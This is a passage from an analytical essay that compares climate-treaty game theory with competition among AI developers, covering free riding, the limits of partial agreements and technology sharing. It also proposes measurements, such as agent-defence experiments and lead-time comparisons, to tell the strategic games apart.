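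Melnick found that countries passed more climate laws after others had done so, whereas the free riders in Varian's model would do less. But an AI developer pursuing a large prize may take advantage of a rival's caution instead of matching it. Going first might therefore work better for climate than the model predicts, and worse for AI.

Climate change and AI differ more sharply when an agreement leaves someone out. A climate treaty that covers 80 per cent of emissions can deal with most of the problem, but an AI agreement that covers 80 per cent of developers may achieve little if an outsider can cause the catastrophe. It could still delay the catastrophe if the outsiders were far behind, so the value of a pause depends heavily on how far ahead the leaders are.

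The remedies for climate change and AI competition come closest to being opposites when they involve sharing technology. If China sells the world cheaper solar panels, every country finds it easier to cut emissions, including China's rivals. Governments that want to slow climate change should therefore encourage competition to improve clean technology and spread it widely. But if an AI developer gives its rivals better AI, it may bring a dangerous level of capability closer. Safety research would be the natural thing to share, but it overlaps with capabilities research, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, so developers cannot always share one without the other. Complete openness might still help by removing the prize for winning, as Gan's model suggests, but it would not keep dangerous models from people who wanted to misuse them.

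Climate change and AI competition seem similar enough that AI negotiators can learn from climate treaties about participation, monitoring and penalties. But it would be a mistake to copy climate policy's reliance on partial agreements and faster innovation before checking how AI's harms combine.

### Measurements that would decide

The most informative measurement for AI would be how much danger a second careless developer adds. Researchers could study this in a closed network by having AI agents defend it against one uncontrolled group of agents, then against two, and comparing the damage. If the second group added almost as much damage as the first, each careless developer would add to the harm, and enough fear could make each one hold back on its own. If the first group did nearly all the damage, developers would need assurance that the others would hold back too. The test could not reproduce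 a real catastrophe, but it would be better than assuming the answer.

The key measurement for the prize is still how long a lead lasts. Researchers would also need to compare that with how long inspectors take to notice cheating, since a six-month lead is much less tempting if rivals will learn of the cheating after two weeks.

Knowing what executives and officials believe would also help tell the games apart. An interviewer could privately ask them whether they would slow down if they had proof that every rival had done so, and if not, whether they would vote for a rule that bound everyone. Some would give whatever answer suited them, so it would help to compare their answers with how they lobbied.

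The future of the climate trap depends on the cost of the last and most expensive emissions cuts. If technology brings that cost below what each country gains from its own cuts, the trap will end without a treaty, and what happens in climate policy after that will offer little guidance for AI.
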